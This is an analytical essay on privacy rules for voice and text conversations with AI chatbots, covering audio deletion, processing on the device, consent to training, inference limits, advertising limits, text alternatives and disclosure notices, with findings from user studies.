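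Such an expectation is a good reason to ask people before using their speech in a new way, but it doesn't show that the use would harm them. Few people would suffer if others learned they had looked for a museum in Atlanta, while a typed admission of an affair can do as much damage as a spoken one. Expectations also adapt, so if every company kept recordings for years, people might come to accept it, and a rule based only on expectations would then protect them least.

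People want safeguards for what they type, too. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* asked 300 American ChatGPT users to judge 30 short scenarios each, in which someone else received their conversations. They found sharing more appropriate if the user had consented, or if the data was anonymous or free of identifying details. Neither the recipient nor the purpose, which ranged from advertising to research, made a detectable difference. The scenarios described ChatGPT conversations in general and did not compare speech with typing.

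### Deleting audio after transcription

The evidence supports a rule that companies delete voice recordings, because software can already learn details such as a speaker's sex and, less reliably, their accent from a few seconds of speech. Once a company has deleted a recording, nobody can use it to recognise the speaker or look for signs of illness. Anthropic already deletes dictation recordings after transcribing them, so the rule is practical for dictation. A model that takes in sound directly doesn't need a transcript to reply, so the equivalent rule would be to delete the audio when the conversation ends.

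Users also worry about storage. In *Convenience vs. Control* (2026), a study of young people's privacy with voice assistants, one young person said, "I worry about what happens to the recording of your voice." *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey about health consultations with language models, in which respondents found sharing mental-health information much less acceptable if the recipient would store it or pass it on. Deleting only the audio would not fully address that concern, because the transcript would remain.

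The main drawback of deleting all recordings is worse speech recognition. *Beyond Privacy Concerns* (Brown, 2023) explains that companies train recognisers on voice data that people have reviewed and labelled, which itself raises privacy concerns. Companies can reasonably object that deletion would most hurt people whom the software already misunderstands, such as those with uncommon accents or speech impairments.

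But companies don't need everyone's recordings. Suppose one in a thousand of the 250 million people who use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features each week has a particular speech impairment. If 10% of them agreed to share their recordings, OpenAI would have recordings from 25,000 speakers. A smaller company would have far fewer, and might have to pay people to take part.

Deletion could also encourage people to say more, if they find it easier to confide in a system that won't keep what they say. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) had 127 people type to a chatbot in two short sessions about a day apart. The chatbot told half of them that it was a "friendly stranger" and would not remember them. It told the rest that it was a "friendly companion" and would remember them, and it displayed their first conversation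 during the second. One session was about loneliness and relationships, and the other was about hobbies and tastes.

When the questions about loneliness came first, people felt more comfortable disclosing to the stranger than to the companion (5.9 against 5.2 out of 7). When those questions came second, comfort did not differ significantly, and people enjoyed the conversation about loneliness more with the companion. The two groups did not differ significantly in how honest they said they had been or how much they wrote, but with about 63 people in each, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on either measure.

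The stranger's promise was also untrue, because the researchers logged its conversations for debugging and word counts, though they did not read them. The chatbot's claims and presentation made some people more comfortable without changing what happened to their data. A company could get the same effect with a promise it doesn't keep, so a deletion rule needs inspections or penalties.

### Processing speech on the device

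If speech never leaves the device, users don't have to trust the company to delete it. *VoiceAlign* (2026) describes a software layer that can process commands locally for older voice-control systems. It contrasts this with cloud services, which may keep or train on the contents of documents and personal messages without explicit consent.

Commands are much easier to process locally than open conversation. A phone may be able to transcribe a confession about gambling, but the strongest language models run on servers, which must receive at least the words to generate a reply. For most conversations, the rule would therefore protect the voice but not the words, and replies could not respond to tone.

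People with older phones could get slower or less accurate transcription. Companies that built their services around the cloud are likely to object, and Amazon has withdrawn local processing from its Echo speakers. A more modest rule would require companies to offer local transcription on devices that can handle it.

### Separate consent for training on audio

Someone who asks an AI about a rash has not necessarily agreed to let the conversation be used to train AI models. In a June 2026 survey of 1,944 American adults, most didn't know that the majority of chatbot services train on conversations by default (PPC Land, *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots*, 2026). DuckDuckGo, which ran the survey, benefits from such findings because it sells a more private alternative.

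Asking for consent first would solve part of the problem. The experiment with 30 scenarios per person suggests that consent makes sharing more acceptable, but according to the summary of the 2023 version of *Speaking in Private*, people still expect privacy after they opt in, especially for what they say aloud. Agreeing once on a sign-up screen is therefore weak evidence that someone accepts every later use of their data.

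Asking for consent aloud is difficult. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023) lists proposals for spoken consent on voice assistants, such as explaining how to withdraw, how to complain and whether the company will track the user elsewhere. Each is sensible, but ten such points at ten seconds each would take 100 seconds. Leschanowsky and colleagues found that people are also less likely to accept spoken requests. It would be better to ask on a screen where there is one, and let people withdraw consent by voice at any time.

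Companies may object that the people who agree will not represent all their users. This is a real drawback, but companies can measure it by testing the recogniser on different groups. Companies that give users a separate choice about audio should still give them a choice about transcripts.

### Unrequested inferences about health and emotion

A ban on unrequested inferences would mainly help people who don't know that software is analysing their voice. McNealy's *Sonic Privacy* describes a "voice intelligence industry" that infers personality and emotional state from voice data to personalise persuasion. An accurate inference can expose an illness, and a wrong one can label a healthy person as ill, as most positive results did in the earlier example of a depression detector.

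There is less evidence that inferences from vocal cues make manipulation effective, so exposure and error are the stronger reasons for a ban. Both can happen even if an advertiser fails to manipulate anyone.

A complete ban on voice analysis would go too far. A conversational model may need to recognise sobbing to reply sensibly, and developers of clinical tools can argue that voice analysis finds some patients doctors would otherwise miss. A narrower rule could let a system respond to tone during a conversation, but bar it from storing a label such as "depressed" or sharing one with anybody else unless the user asks. The rule should also cover text, since software can infer depression from transcripts.

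### Limits on advertising

Advertising can expose a conversation even when it doesn't persuade anyone. For example, an advert for debt advice on a shared tablet could reveal to a partner that the user had discussed debt. *Convenience vs. Control* reports that young people saw related adverts after using voice assistants and concluded that companies had shared their conversations. The adverts are weak evidence of sharing, because the same person may have searched for the product elsewhere. The study recommends keeping voice data out of advertising unless the user opts in.

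Evidence that people object to advertising in particular is mixed. In the Atlanta experiment, speaking made people less receptive to a targeted advert, but in the scenario experiment, advertising was not detectably less acceptable than other purposes. Limits on using voice data for advertising would also do little to stop active promotion like that tested by Salvi and colleagues, because it needs no personal information.

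Under these limits, companies that rely on advertising would lose revenue, and might charge more or offer less for free. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, says chatbot providers are beginning to compete on trust, which could offset some of the loss. To have much effect, the limits would have to cover words as well as sound.

### A text alternative

Someone who can type doesn't have to create a recording or let people nearby hear a question about an infection. Many people would probably welcome the option to type. In the first study of *Speaking in Private*, typists were more comfortable answering than speakers (6.15 against 4.46 out of 9). The third study found a smaller gap (6.54 against 5.51), and the second found no significant difference. Participants did the second study at home because of the pandemic, so familiar surroundings may have made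 speaking easier.

A text option costs little to add to an app that already has a keyboard. Makers of screenless speakers and operators of telephone services have more reason to object, since they would need an app or a text-message service. Text should supplement voice rather than replace it, because some people can't easily read or type.

This rule might not reduce disclosure. In the iPhone experiment by Schober and colleagues, people gave more unflattering answers by text, so some users might type things they would never say aloud. But they would be choosing how to reveal something, and that choice is valuable even if they reveal more.

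### Notices at the moment of disclosure

Most people don't think about privacy during a task, so a well-timed notice might help. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) tested such a notice on ten computer science students, who used an imitation of ChatGPT to work with documents such as leases and emails. In the first session, eight students showed no sign of trying to protect the personal details in the documents.

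In the second session, when a student pressed "send", a panel highlighted items such as names and social security numbers and gave options to remove, replace or generalise them. Of the nine students who tried to send such details, three disguised everything the panel had flagged, five disguised some of it and one disguised nothing.

By design, the panel did not flag health and financial details, and only one student looked for anything it had missed. Another student stopped disguising details after turning off training and memory. So a notice can protect the items it flags without making people more careful about the rest. However, the researchers supplied the documents, and people may treat their own secrets differently.

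*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 188 people typed answers to a chatbot's questions about using AI in job interviews. One group could then edit the transcript with suggestions from a language model, another could edit it unaided, and a third could not edit it. Editing with suggestions cut identifying details by 41.2%, while unaided editing increased them by 2.6%. The quality of the answers did not differ significantly between groups.

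Among people who received suggestions, those who had revealed the most removed the smallest share. The quarter with the most identifying details started with an average of 13.3 and removed 36%, while the quarter with the fewest started with 3.5 and removed 62%. Identifying details are also only one kind of sensitive information. The software could suggest replacing an employer's name, but it was not designed to flag an admission of cheating in an interview.

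Both experiments used typed chats. For voice, letting users edit afterwards would probably work better than warning them before sending, because the user has already said an account number by the time software recognises it. A voice service could show the transcript at the end and let the user delete parts of it, but it would also have to erase the matching sections of the recording.

Warnings can also fail or do harm. In an experiment described in Penn State's *Interactive apps, AI chatbots promote playfulness, reduce privacy concerns*, 216 people signed up for a simulated fitness app. Interactivity made them more absorbed and less concerned about privacy, so a chatty, playful notice could reduce the concern it is meant to raise. Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer (2026), in *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition*, describe the opposite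 risk, that people hold back online when they become more aware of data collection.

People who need help have the most to lose by withholding sensitive information. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) reports that people seeking emotional support told chatbots things they would not tell another person, partly because the chatbots seemed private. But American health privacy law does not protect these conversations. A warning that stops someone from mentioning suicidal thoughts could do more harm than the data collection. Limits on what companies do with the conversation protect that person without discouraging them from speaking openly.

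### Whether voice needs rules of its own

Bonezzi and colleagues call for stronger privacy protection for what people disclose aloud, even though they find that voice can either increase or decrease disclosure. Their concern about vocal cues and background noise applies either way, because typing reveals neither. The case for protecting spoken words more strictly than typed ones is weaker, because if people admit more by text, a rule that protects only speech could leave the franker conversations less protected.

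Each measure has a version that makes sense whether people disclose more to voice or text AI, and a stricter version whose justification depends mainly on people disclosing more to voice AI.

| Measure | Holds whichever mode draws more disclosure | Depends mainly on voice drawing more |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Delete audio soon after use | Delete transcripts of speech sooner than typed chats |
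| Local processing | Keep recordings on the device where possible | Keep spoken words on the device, but not typed ones |
| Consent to training | Ask about audio and text separately | Ask only about speech |
| Inference | Restrict health and emotion labels from sound or words | Restrict labels from spoken words, but not typed ones |
| Advertising | Limit the use of sensitive conversations in either mode | Limit only the use of spoken conversations |
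| Text alternative | Offer text for comfort and to avoid being overheard | Steer people to text so that they reveal less |
| Notices | Flag risky details in either mode | Warn only people who speak |

People's stricter expectations give the voice-only versions some support, but those versions would miss most emotional conversations. If 3% of conversations are spoken, roughly the share of audio turns in the logs that Karnam and colleagues collected, and emotional conversations are 3 to 10 times as common in speech as in text, in line with what Phang and colleagues found, then voice would account for only about 8% to 24% of all emotional conversations. That share has probably risen as more people use voice, but a company could still hold far more intimate conversations that were typed.
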